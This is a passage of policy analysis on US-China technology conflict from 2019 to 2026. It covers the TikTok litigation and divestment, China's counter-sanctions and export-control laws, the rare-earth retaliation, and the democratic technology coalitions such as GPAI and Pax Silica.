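TikTok won on a different ground. Congress had barred presidents from using the emergency-powers law to restrict, directly or indirectly, "informational materials" such as films, photographs and news. The government argued that it was regulating only business services, not videos. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington disagreed because cutting off those services would stop Americans from sharing videos, and he blocked the download ban on 27 September. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania, ruling for three people who made a living on TikTok, also blocked the measures due in November. She said the government had described the threat in hypothetical terms.

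These rulings were preliminary, but they show that it was much harder to act against an app than against a chip order. When the Bureau of Industry and Security blacklisted SenseTime, few Americans suffered a loss they could sue over. Banning TikTok or WeChat would have affected millions of people with speech rights, so the president had to convince judges as well as officials that there was an emergency.

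The difference in grounds mattered for later policy because Congress can change a statutory limit on presidential power but cannot override the First Amendment with ordinary legislation.

Shortly before leaving office, Trump extended the approach to Alipay, WeChat Pay and other Chinese apps in *Addressing the Threat Posed by Applications and Other Software* (Trump, 2021). On 9 June 2021, President Biden revoked this order and the two from August 2020. He told the Commerce Department to review apps connected to foreign adversaries case by case, based on evidence. The order to sell TikTok's US business remained in effect while the investment committee negotiated with the company.

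### An entertainment algorithm as a security asset

Arguments about dual-use technology usually concern products with military uses, such as chips and drones. TikTok's algorithm was trained on comedy sketches and dance routines, but the US government treated it as a possible instrument of foreign influence, and the Chinese government treated it as national technology that should not be exported without permission. Both positions would apply at least as easily to a chatbot, which also collects personal details and affects what its users read.

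The American measures concerned ownership. They set no standard for recommendation algorithms, so an American company could have ranked content and collected data in the same way. China regulated the algorithms themselves. From March 2022, it required companies to register algorithms capable of mobilizing public opinion and to let users switch off personalized recommendations. It also required them to promote "mainstream values", which makes the rules a poor model for anyone worried about political control of what users see.

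### From a forced sale to a licence

In December 2022 Congress banned TikTok from federal devices, and in April 2024 it passed a law requiring app stores and hosting companies to drop TikTok by 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. The law also prohibited any continuing "operational relationship". Trump (2025) acknowledged in *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* that this includes cooperation on operating a recommendation algorithm.

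The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. It assumed that free speech was at stake but held that the government's interest in protecting the data of some 170 million users justified the law, without relying on the danger of content manipulation. TikTok went offline for about half a day, then returned after Trump, who had come to like the app, promised not to enforce the law. He repeatedly postponed enforcement, and the attorney general assured Apple, Google and others in letters that they faced no liability. Rozenshtein (2025) objected in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that this let a president nullify Congress's foreign-affairs powers whenever they were inconvenient.

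American and Chinese negotiators reached a framework in Madrid in September 2025. By then TikTok had become one bargaining point among several, alongside tariffs, semiconductors and rare earths, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025). The deal closed in January 2026. Its terms, as announced in Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, differ from the 2020 proposal mostly in who holds the shares:

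| | 2020 proposal | 2026 joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 80%, by its own account | 19.9% |
| Oracle | 12.5% | 15% |
| Others | Walmart 7.5% | Silver Lake 15%, MGX of Abu Dhabi 15%, smaller investors 35.1% |
| Algorithm | Stays with ByteDance; Oracle may inspect the code | ByteDance licenses a copy; the venture retrains it on US data in Oracle's cloud |

The change of ownership is less complete than the table suggests. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would hold nearly a third of the venture. TikTok's global business also keeps control of US e-commerce, advertising and marketing. ByteDance keeps the algorithm's intellectual property and licenses it for a fee, according to a memo by TikTok's chief executive cited in Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service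 analysis likewise describes ByteDance as the algorithm's owner and says the venture holds a licensed copy.

Retraining adjusts the copy's predictions using the behaviour of American users. This could remove some biases that ByteDance had put into the trained model, but it might not remove a rule written into the surrounding code. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the 2024 law, asked whether the venture would retrain the whole system or only part of it, and how it would review ByteDance's updates. He also cited a Justice Department filing that gave the code's length as two billion lines. Oracle had estimated that reviewing it would take three years, and the department had argued that even a full review could not prove that the code's purposes were benign.

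In July 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the ban on using TikTok on federal devices no longer applied, because ByteDance had no controlling stake and its staff could not directly access the protected data. The office relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel for these facts. On 10 August, Vought (2026) told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* that officials could use TikTok on government devices again.

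### Was the risk ever demonstrated?

The fear about data turned out to be partly justified. In 2022 leaked recordings revealed that engineers in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data, and ByteDance later admitted that employees had looked up journalists' data while trying to find the source of leaks. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* cites both episodes as reasons concern grew. The episodes prove that ByteDance staff could abuse the data and that some did, for the company's purposes. A former executive alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that Party officials inside ByteDance had used TikTok data to identify protesters in Hong Kong. ByteDance denied this, and no public evidence has settled the matter.

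The case that China has used TikTok for covert influence in the United States is weaker. ByteDance does work with the Chinese state at home. The Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok A Threat to U.S. National Security* describes ByteDance's agreement to help the Ministry of Public Security reach a larger audience, and its arrangements for cyber police to flag content for removal. But when the US government defended the 2024 law in court, it acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw.

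Manipulation of TikTok's recommendations would be hard to detect, so the lack of proof is only modestly reassuring. A government may also reasonably act before an adversary uses a capability, particularly if it would never find out afterwards. American policymakers came to argue this way, as Open Terms Archive notes. They treated the possibility created by ByteDance's ownership and Chinese law as sufficient reason to act, however likely it was.

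That argument supports precautions better than it supports the emergency ban of 2020, and it is hard to reconcile with how the dispute ended. ByteDance still owns the algorithm, so if Chinese ownership was intolerable, Washington should still be worried. If retraining, American data storage and outside inspection are enough, the government could have tested similar safeguards years earlier. Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observed that the settlement looks a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed. The new venture has different shareholders and a mostly American board, which may make its safeguards more trustworthy, but outsiders can't yet check them. China Daily, in *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), quickly presented the lifting of the device ban as proof that the restrictions had always been about ownership and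 geopolitics.

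## China's legal and diplomatic countermeasures, 2019–2022

China responded to American restrictions in part by changing its export catalogue, which complicated the sale of TikTok. Between September 2020 and June 2021, the Chinese government also adopted five sets of rules that it could use against foreign sanctions, export controls and the companies that carried them out. It rarely used these rules before 2023, so American technology controls seemed to carry almost no risk of retaliation.

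China did retaliate in other ways. It answered Trump's tariffs with its own, and in December 2018 it detained two Canadians nine days after Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States. Beijing denied that the cases were connected but freed both men on the day Canada released Meng, in September 2021.

### Five instruments

China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) announced an Unreliable Entity List on 31 May 2019, about two weeks after BIS blacklisted Huawei. WilmerHale's *China's Unreliable Entities List* (2020) describes the list as a countermeasure to American export controls. The ministry published the rules almost 16 months after the announcement, a day before the American bans on TikTok and WeChat were due to begin.

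The name of China's Unreliable Entity List imitates that of the US Entity List, but the two work differently. The US list restricts what a listed company can buy. Under the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020), officials can punish a foreign company for suspending "normal transactions" with a Chinese one, or for endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. They can also set the company a deadline to change its behaviour, and must remove it from the list if it does so and repairs the damage by then.

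China began preparing its Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, well before the Huawei dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020) dates the first draft to June 2017. The law replaced scattered ministry rules with one national licensing system. It also permits countermeasures against any country that endangers China by "abusing export control measures", as translated in China Daily's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020).

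The blocking rules of January 2021 let the Ministry of Commerce forbid compliance with a foreign law that stops Chinese companies from trading with third countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed on 10 June, passed after two readings instead of the usual three (Huang and Tang, 2021, *China Enacts the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law*). All 14 vice-chairs of the legislature's standing committee were themselves under US sanctions (The Daily Star, *China passes law to counter sanctions*). On the same day, the legislature passed the Data Security Law, which has its own short retaliation clause.

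| Instrument | Trigger | Target | Penalty | First prominent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List | Cutting off Chinese customers, or endangering China's interests | Foreign companies, organizations and people | Trade, investment and entry bans; fines | February 2023, Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon unit, over arms for Taiwan |
| Export Control Law | Exporting controlled goods without a licence, or selling to a blacklisted buyer | Exporters, and foreigners who break the rules | Fines of up to 20 times the value of the sale | August 2023, gallium and germanium |
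| Blocking rules | A foreign law that obstructs Chinese trade with third countries | Anyone who obeys that law after MOFCOM forbids it | Fines, damages | May 2026, US sanctions on five oil refineries |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | "Discriminatory" measures against Chinese people or companies | People and organizations that helped make or apply the measures, and their families | Visa bans, frozen assets, a ban on dealings; damages | July 2021, Wilbur Ross and six others |
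| Data Security Law, Article 26 | Discriminatory limits on trade or investment in data and data technology | The country responsible | Unspecified "reciprocal measures" | None well known |

In 2021, China sanctioned Wilbur Ross, who had been commerce secretary when BIS blacklisted Huawei and SMIC. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave American measures over Hong Kong as the reason in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Decision to Impose Sanctions* (2021). Ross had left office six months earlier, so the sanctions did Washington almost no harm.

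### Borrowed designs

Most of these ideas came from abroad. The European Union adopted a blocking statute in 1996 to protect its companies from American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and Canada, Japan and Mexico also have blocking laws, according to China Justice Observer's *An Introduction to China's “Blocking Statute”* (2021). Japan's 2004 law lets companies recover losses from lawsuits under an old American anti-dumping act. The EU lists the foreign laws it blocks in an annex, whereas MOFCOM decides case by case, which gives China more flexibility but gives companies less warning.

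The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law works much like the US Treasury's main sanctions list, which freezes assets and bans dealings with the people on it. But a Chinese freeze mostly hurts people with property or business in China, whereas the American list can hurt people almost anywhere because banks need dollars. The Export Control Law shares many administrative features with foreign systems, according to DLA Piper's *China's New Export Control Law* (2020). Since 2024 China has also claimed authority over some foreign-made goods with Chinese content, as the United States had long done with American content.

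The Data Security Law bars companies from handing data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. The EU's data-protection regulation has a similar but weaker provision, which allows such transfers if a treaty or another part of the regulation permits them.

These parallels support Beijing's argument that it was only doing what others did. The main difference is that the Chinese rules are easier to trigger. "Development interests" could cover almost any commercial loss, so ordinary business decisions can become security matters. Companies also can't go to court to challenge countermeasures imposed under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

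### A supplier caught between two laws

Suppose a Japanese company sells Huawei camera sensors worth $200 million a year and has a factory in Suzhou, near Shanghai. The United States extends its foreign direct product rule to these sensors, and the company has no American licence. If it keeps shipping, it breaks US law and may lose access to American equipment and customers. If it stops, MOFCOM's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021) could lead to the following:

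1. Huawei must report the problem to MOFCOM within 30 days.
2. MOFCOM may issue a prohibition order against the US rule. Until it does, the supplier can obey Washington without breaking the blocking rules.
3. Once there is an order, Huawei can sue the supplier in a Chinese court for its losses.
4. The Suzhou subsidiary can ask MOFCOM for an exemption and should get an answer within 30 days. The text offers this only to Chinese people and organizations, so the Japanese parent apparently can't apply, though Huawei could sue it.

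If American investigators want the Suzhou factory's sales records to check that the company has obeyed, the Data Security Law also requires the subsidiary to get Chinese permission before handing them over.

The supplier will probably still obey Washington. If Huawei wins $50 million in damages, ending sales to Huawei would cost the supplier $250 million in the first year, including the damages and lost sales. But if the supplier earns $1 billion a year from American customers, defying the United States could cost it far more. TSMC also chose to obey Washington in 2020.

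The blocking rules would not apply to an American supplier, because no third country is involved. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law probably narrowed this gap by letting Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out a discriminatory foreign measure, even without a prohibition order. But Jones Day's *China Boosts Enforcement of Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2025) notes that Chinese law does not specify which measures count as discriminatory. Huang and Tang also doubt that a Chinese court could enforce a judgment against a company with no assets in China, so the threat is greatest for companies that have invested there.

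In the first known lawsuit, a Chinese marine engineering firm sued a foreign supplier that had suspended payments after a third country imposed sanctions on the firm. The parties settled, and the supplier paid after that country's regulator licensed the payment, Jones Day reports. Because the licence removed the conflict of laws, the case is a weak test of Chinese power. In 2026, a Chinese energy company brought larger claims against the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks over about $40 million that the banks had frozen or passed to the US Treasury, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

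### Data principles and a trade complaint

China also tried to win support abroad. On 8 September 2020, a month after the State Department expanded its Clean Network campaign, Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed a Global Initiative on Data Security. Under the initiative, governments would not conduct mass surveillance of other countries, take data stored abroad without permission or make their companies bring foreign data home. They would judge data security on evidence, an obvious reference to American claims about Huawei and TikTok. Companies would not build back doors into their products.

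The Arab League signed a joint version of China's Global Initiative on Data Security in March 2021, and five Central Asian countries followed in June 2022. The United States and its main allies did not join. The proposal had no means of verification, and China's intelligence law requires companies to help the state, so Western governments had little reason to rely on it. But several of the principles were reasonable, and the United States was poorly placed to object to a ban on mass surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

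On 12 December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) about American restrictions on chips, which the United States had greatly expanded two months earlier. The United States replied that the WTO was not the appropriate place to settle national security issues. It relied on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a country take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. The United States holds that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. WTO panels have rejected that view since 2019, and three days before China's complaint, one rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium.

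The American argument was stronger for chips than for steel, because the WTO's security exception covers trade that indirectly supplies armed forces. Even a Chinese victory would have achieved little, because the United States had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body. That body stopped working in December 2019, so a country that lost could appeal and leave the case unresolved. Two years after China filed it, the complaint was still at the consultation stage. It was useful mainly as a public statement that the American controls broke trade rules, and China would soon need the same exception for its own controls.

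### Why China held back

The simplest explanation for China's restraint is that it depended on foreign chips. It imported about $350 billion worth in 2020, more than it spent on crude oil, and expelling Qualcomm or Intel would have hurt Chinese phone and computer makers first. But China already dominated the supply of rare earths, which manufacturers use in strong magnets. Xi visited a rare-earth magnet factory in May 2019, four days after the United States added Huawei to its Entity List, and state media hinted at an embargo, but China did not impose one.

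Another explanation is that Beijing did not want to frighten investors. When the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law passed, a legal expert said in the state newspaper China Daily that its target "has never been those coming to invest and develop in proper ways", as Cao reports in *NPC passes law countering foreign sanctions*. In August 2021 the legislature shelved a plan to extend the law to Hong Kong, where it worried international banks. Beijing had less foreign investment to protect by 2023, when, on one official measure, foreign direct investment into China fell by about 80 per cent to $33 billion, although retaliation was hardly the main cause.

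A third reading is that China was patiently building its tools. Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026) describe an export-control system that China "quietly constructed over the past decade". China had a good legal reason to build one after the WTO ruled in 2014 against its export quotas on rare earths. Beijing had defended the quotas as conservation, and licences based on national security would be easier to justify. It also made sense to hold back from using the controls, since restrictions could push buyers to other suppliers. After a dispute in 2010 interrupted Chinese supplies, Japan found other sources and cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90 to 60 per cent.

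China's countermeasures look more improvised than planned. China announced a blacklist in 2019 but wrote the rules for it 16 months later. It did not use its blocking rules for five years, and then applied them over Iranian oil, not chips.

Concern about investors best explains why China left the entity list and blocking rules unused, since both would mainly have hurt foreign companies doing business in China. Its weakness in chips explains why it did not retaliate there. Patience is most convincing as an explanation for its restraint on minerals, where China already had market power but lacked a modern licensing law until December 2020. The October 2022 chip controls gave Beijing a much stronger reason to act.

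### Micron, metals and magnets

In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that products from the memory-chip maker Micron had failed a cybersecurity review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. This was China's first major retaliation against an American chip company, and it used none of the five instruments. The regulator published no technical evidence. Micron estimated that a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue was at risk. China had chosen its target carefully, because buyers could get memory chips from South Korean and Chinese companies instead.

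The mineral controls had a wider reach, and each came within days of a foreign measure:

| Chinese measure | What had just happened | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | The Netherlands published limits on chip-making machines | Not suspended |
| December 2024: ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | The US tightened its chip controls | Suspended until 27 January 2027; ban on military users remains |
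| April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | Trump announced worldwide tariffs | In force |
| October 2025: licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign-made goods | The US adopted its affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China produced about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium, which is used in radar, power electronics and LEDs. AI chips are made mainly of silicon, so China's 2023 export controls were more of an irritation than a threat to the AI industry.

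The rare-earth licensing requirement of April 2025 did much more damage. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it had run out of magnets. In July the United States lifted recent restrictions on chip-design software and allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 AI chip to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the Nvidia decision to the agreement on magnets.

The October 2025 rules were closer to the American foreign direct product rule. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would have reviewed licence applications case by case when the goods were for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend these rules along with the American affiliates rule.

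The two sides have since extended the truce for short periods. China announced a two-month extension on 9 November 2026, which *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) connects to an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) stresses that the April 2025 licences still apply, including to dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for the magnets in electric cars and missiles. The later suspension of controls on gallium and related materials does not lift the ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

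China has also become bolder with its legal tools. In May 2026, MOFCOM issued its first prohibition order under the 2021 Blocking Rules, against US sanctions on five refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. Trivium China's *China invokes Blocking Rules for first time to combat US sanctions* (2026) interprets the order as a sign of growing confidence. But Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes it as measured, because MOFCOM chose the 2021 rules over a new regulation that could reach further abroad.

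### Was the risk of retaliation really low?

Many people in Washington believed that technology controls carried little risk of retaliation. That was roughly true up to 2022 and remained mostly true of retaliation in chips, but it was a bad forecast for minerals. Evidence of the risk was available at the time. China had published its new laws, the US Geological Survey reported China's share of gallium and rare-earth production every year, and Xi's factory visit was a clear signal. People underestimated the threat because they took China's restraint as proof that it couldn't retaliate.

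China's retaliation for the chip controls was arguably modest as of 2023, consisting of the loss of some Micron sales and a licensing system for two minor metals. Defenders of the controls can also point out that the worst retaliation, in April 2025, was a response to tariffs. But the dispute in October 2025 followed an export-control rule, and the United States had to suspend that rule to get relief.

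China's leverage may shrink as other countries open mines and refineries, but that takes years. A careful analyst in 2022 would therefore have considered both the sales American companies stood to lose from export controls and the chance that Washington would later have to trade away some of those controls to keep American factories running.

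## Coalitions of democracies against Chinese technology, 2019–2022

American restrictions worked less well when other rich countries did not adopt them, because China could often buy from Japan, South Korea or Europe instead. Beijing would also find it harder to punish a dozen governments than one. American officials and think tanks therefore promoted techno-democratic coalitions, groups of democracies that coordinate technology policy, at least partly to counter China. In an early attempt in May 2019, officials from about 30 countries met in Prague and drew up non-binding guidelines on the security of 5G phone networks. Several groups with more formal structures followed, and they issued many statements of principle but took very little joint action.

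### Twelve countries and a long agenda

Jared Cohen, a Google executive, and Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, made the best-known case for a coalition of democracies in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay. They argued that China, Russia and other autocracies were already working together in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, while democracies dealt with each problem separately. Their main example was Huawei. Washington had threatened to withhold intelligence from allies that used the company's 5G equipment, yet many were still considering it because no other supplier offered a full range of equipment so cheaply.

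Cohen and Fontaine proposed a "T-12" made up of the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, Sweden, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and Israel. These countries would start by sharing information on supply chains and Chinese 5G. They would then agree on rules for facial recognition, coordinate export controls on surveillance tools and help poorer countries pay for alternatives to Huawei. Joint controls on chip-making equipment would come later.

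The British government had suggested a similar "D10" that May, made up of the G7 countries plus Australia, India and South Korea, mainly to find other 5G suppliers. Neither list included the Netherlands or Taiwan, the two places that mattered most for advanced chips after the United States. Cohen and Fontaine thought both might join the T-12 later. *Common Code*, a CNAS report from the same month as their essay, included the Netherlands in its proposed alliance from the start but left out India.

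Cohen and Fontaine left China out of the T-12 because the group was meant to coordinate a response to it. They also rejected the existing forums. The G20 included China and Russia, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 37 members were mostly rich democracies, was too large. They expected Beijing to treat the T-12 as a threat but thought disunity would do more harm. They were willing to work with autocracies on AI safety but wanted to limit the autocracies' involvement.

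### What governments built

No government created a T-12 or a permanent D10. These are the main groups that did appear:

| Group | Members at launch | Task | Staff and money | Main output | Attitude to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Network (2020) | Over 30 countries, by US count | Keep Chinese companies out of networks, app stores, clouds and cables | Run by the State Department | Pledges, mostly on 5G | Named as the threat |
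| Global Partnership on AI (June 2020) | 14 countries and the EU | Put AI principles into practice | Small secretariat, two expert centres, voluntary funding | Expert reports | Named by US officials, not in the founding statement |
| Quad technology working group (March 2021) | Australia, India, Japan, US | Standards, telecoms suppliers, supply chains | No secretariat | Principles on technology (September 2021) | Not named |
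| Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative (December 2021) | Australia, Denmark, Norway, US | Stop exports of surveillance tools to abusive governments | No secretariat | Voluntary code (March 2023) | Not named |
| Declaration for the Future of the Internet (April 2022) | About 60 partners | Keep the internet open and secure | No secretariat | The declaration itself | Not named |

In September 2020, the Pentagon convened the AI Partnership for Defense, where officials from 13 countries exchanged views on using military AI responsibly.

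Of these coalitions, the Clean Network was the most openly hostile to China. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo began it in April 2020 with a rule for 5G traffic at American diplomatic sites and added five more parts in August. Lawfare described the strategy as an attempt to purge everything Chinese from American telecoms and the internet, and to make Chinese products less attractive abroad. According to Fidler's *Clean Network Program*, the State Department said that more than 30 countries were taking part. But iTnews' *Trump seeks to clear out China from networks worldwide* reported that Washington had given no technical details of how it would keep carriers and undersea cables "clean", and joining usually meant little more than a promise about 5G suppliers.

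Britain's change of policy suggests that export controls had more influence than pledges. In January 2020 the British government let Huawei supply a limited part of its 5G network, despite heavy American lobbying. It reversed the decision in July, after the new foreign direct product rule made Huawei's chip supply unreliable.

The Quad, an informal grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, was much more discreet about China. Webster and Sherman pointed out in *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* that the statements from its September 2021 summit never mentioned China, although China's growing strength was the obvious reason for the group. India in particular was wary of anything that looked like an alliance.

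The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative applied the reasoning behind the American surveillance listings internationally. It did not mention China, partly because China was not the only offender. The United States had just blacklisted NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware governments had used against journalists and activists. Cohen and Fontaine had included Israel in their proposed T-12 and named NSO as a likely source of disputes within the group.

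### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) was the only group in the table devoted to AI, and countering China was not its original purpose. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an expert panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The Trump administration, the last holdout in the G7, refused to join, arguing that too much attention to regulation would slow American innovation.

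The United States abandoned its boycott of the global AI partnership in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, accused China of "twisting technology" in ways that threatened civil liberties, and told Bloomberg that the partnership would be an important check on China's approach to AI. But he had also worked hard to ensure that it "would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body", according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership*. This restriction weakened the partnership as a check on China, because a body that could not set standards could do little about Kratsios's complaint that Chinese companies were shaping international standards on facial recognition at the United Nations.

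In the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founders promised to support AI consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values". Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) says the United States joined partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The United States also had the name changed from "International Panel on AI" because the administration wanted no association with climate change.

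GPAI then had trouble producing anything useful. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran its working groups, so the other members felt that Canada and France controlled it. Governments found it almost impossible to fund centres that belonged to another government. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small or voluntary. Staff kept leaving because funding was uncertain. Many experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries wanted practical tools from them. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

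### Why so little came of them

A joint restriction that slightly hurt the United States could seriously damage an ally that depended more on exports to China. In 2021, China bought about a quarter of South Korea's goods exports and over a third of Australia's, but less than a tenth of America's. Trade does not fully explain countries' choices, though. Australia had banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, before the United States blacklisted the company, and it did not back down when China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and coal in 2020.

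Many European leaders also disliked the idea of a bloc. The EU concluded an investment agreement with China in December 2020, three weeks before Biden took office, even though his incoming national security adviser had publicly hinted that it should wait. The European Parliament froze the agreement the following May. In February 2021 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that joining together against China would be counterproductive. Trump had recently imposed tariffs on European goods too, so European governments had reason to doubt that a US-led technology alliance would always serve their interests.

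There was also no agreement on which countries counted as democracies. Singapore was a founding member of GPAI, but Biden did not invite it to his Summit for Democracy in December 2021. India was in the T-12, the D10, GPAI and the Quad, yet it shut down the internet more often than any other country and did not sign the Declaration for the Future of the Internet. Niger signed the declaration a year after cutting off its own internet following an election. Applying strict criteria would have excluded useful partners, but without them the label "democratic" was hard to take seriously.

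Hardly anyone was responsible for following up on the promises. Brookings' *Battle lines for the future of the internet* warned that the internet declaration would need sustained work by offices in the State and Commerce Departments that had long been short of resources. Cohen and Fontaine had wanted an informal group without a large secretariat, like the early G7. That arrangement can work when heads of government attend and tell their ministries to carry out what they agreed, but it works less well for a working group of officials.

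Even willing allies often lacked the legal tools to match American controls. Most European governments had no equivalent of the Entity List and could mainly control specific goods on lists agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that includes Russia and decides by consensus. EU members issue their own export licences, so Brussels could not simply create a blacklist for all of them. A Danish or Australian version of the foreign direct product rule would have reached very few factories, because the American rule relies on the large number of factories that use American machines and software.

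### Did they prepare the way for chip controls?

Defenders of these groups say they should be judged by what they made possible later. CNAS's *The Case for an Alliance of Techno-Democracies* (2021) presented a technology alliance in the context of techno-nationalism, in which each country tries to bring factories home and become self-sufficient. Defenders also argue that governments that had spent years discussing Chinese technology together would find it easier to act together on important matters, such as the controls on chip-making equipment that the Netherlands and Japan agreed to tighten in 2023.

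The EU–US Trade and Technology Council, set up in June 2021, had a working group on export controls that helped officials coordinate restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Ideas for cooperation among allies also reached people in power. Tarun Chhabra, who helped write CSET's *Agile Alliances*, a report on how the United States could work with allies to promote democratic values in AI, later worked on the chip controls at the White House.

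But the link between these groups and chip export controls is weak. The United States had persuaded the Dutch government to block exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines in 2019, before any of the groups in the table existed. It announced its own controls in October 2022 without waiting for its allies, then negotiated privately with the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies made the equipment. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes separate American arrangements on chips and minerals, including export alignment with the Netherlands and Japan, rather than joint policymaking by twelve democracies. The groups probably helped officials learn about each other's laws, but the United States would very likely have put the same pressure on the Dutch and Japanese without them.

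### Did they split AI governance?

Other critics complained that these groups did too much. *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* argues that clubs of techno-democracies and techno-autocracies ignore how closely people and their technologies are connected. If democracies and China write rules for AI separately, they may end up with incompatible rules and no habit of talking to each other.

None of the groups in the table replaced a forum that included China. The internet declaration left the International Telecommunication Union and the UN's Internet Governance Forum in place, and China continued to take part in both. Peter Micek of the campaign group Access Now criticized the declaration for duplicating existing work, calling it "redundant and distracting in many ways" in Scoop's *Empty Promises*. The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative worked alongside the Wassenaar Arrangement,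 to which China had never belonged. In the same years, China endorsed AI principles at the G20 and UNESCO.

GPAI is the hardest case. China belongs to the climate panel on which Canada and France modelled their idea, and a similar panel on AI could have given Chinese and American scientists a place to assess risks together. If rivalry prevented such a panel, that would be a real loss. However, Canada and France based their proposal on human rights and took it to the G7, so China might well have been left out even if the United States had not joined.

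GPAI's written membership criteria would not necessarily have excluded China. Its *Terms of Reference* (2022) required applicants to accept the values in either the OECD's AI principles or a list of principles in an annex. China had already endorsed the G20's AI principles, which drew on the OECD's. But applicants also had to show a commitment to responsible AI in practice, which gave members wide discretion to refuse. China does not appear to have applied.

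The history of those principles also supports a more favourable view of small groups. The G7 began discussing AI principles in 2016, the OECD adopted its own in May 2019, and the G20, including China, endorsed a version a month later. Brookings argues that like-minded countries can move quickly and then provide the basis for wider agreements. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, likewise prefer many overlapping bodies to a single central one. Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote the Brookings piece on GPAI and co-wrote the 2025 paper, used to run the OECD directorate responsible for AI. Starting with a small group works best when the group is not openly directed against the country that has to sign later. Kratsios presented GPAI as an answer to China, which the OECD had not done with its principles.

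The more plausible drawback is that recruiting members for coalitions left less time for talks with Beijing, since few officials worked on international AI policy in these years. Nobody has measured how large this effect was.

### From democracies to supply chains

The Biden administration dropped the Clean Network name in 2021, though it kept urging allies to avoid Huawei. GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024, which gave it 44 member countries, a steadier budget and a direct way to influence policy. The OECD had the staff that the newer groups lacked, although Cohen and Fontaine had dismissed it as too large.

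GPAI now has 46 member countries as well as the EU, and China is still not a member, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. A new member must pay €20,000 a year and needs the consent of every existing member. In February 2026 GPAI welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia and spoke of expanding "on the basis of shared values" (GPAI 2026). Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so those shared values can no longer be the democratic values in the founding statement.

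The American government has moved further toward choosing partners more for what they can supply than for whether they are democracies. In December 2025 the second Trump administration launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the minerals, chips, energy and other inputs that AI needs. The first signatories were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). By June 2026 the group had 24 members, including Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, and 35 countries signed a separate declaration on the opportunities of AI, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

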